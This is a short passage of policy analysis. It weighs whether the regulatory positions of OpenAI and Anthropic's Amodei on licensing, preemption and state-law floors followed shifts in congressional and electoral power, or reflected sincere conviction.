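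Changes in position that follow political power are evidence of calculation, but sincere leaders can be calculating too. OpenAI asked for licensing under a Democratic Senate, opposed prior approval under a Republican one, and asked for mandatory rules seven weeks before an election that the Democrats won. That last request also came after the attack on Hugging Face, so the election may have had little to do with it.

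Anthropic's positions follow politics less closely. Amodei opposed the ban on state laws while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and in June 2026 he asked for a hostile administration to have the power to block his models. But the company offered Congress preemption in the autumn, while Republicans still had the majority, and Amodei proposed a floor for state laws four weeks after the Democrats' victory. If Cimino is right that preemption was a concession to get a law passed, a sincere company could have made both offers. So could a company that only wanted the lightest law each Congress would accept.
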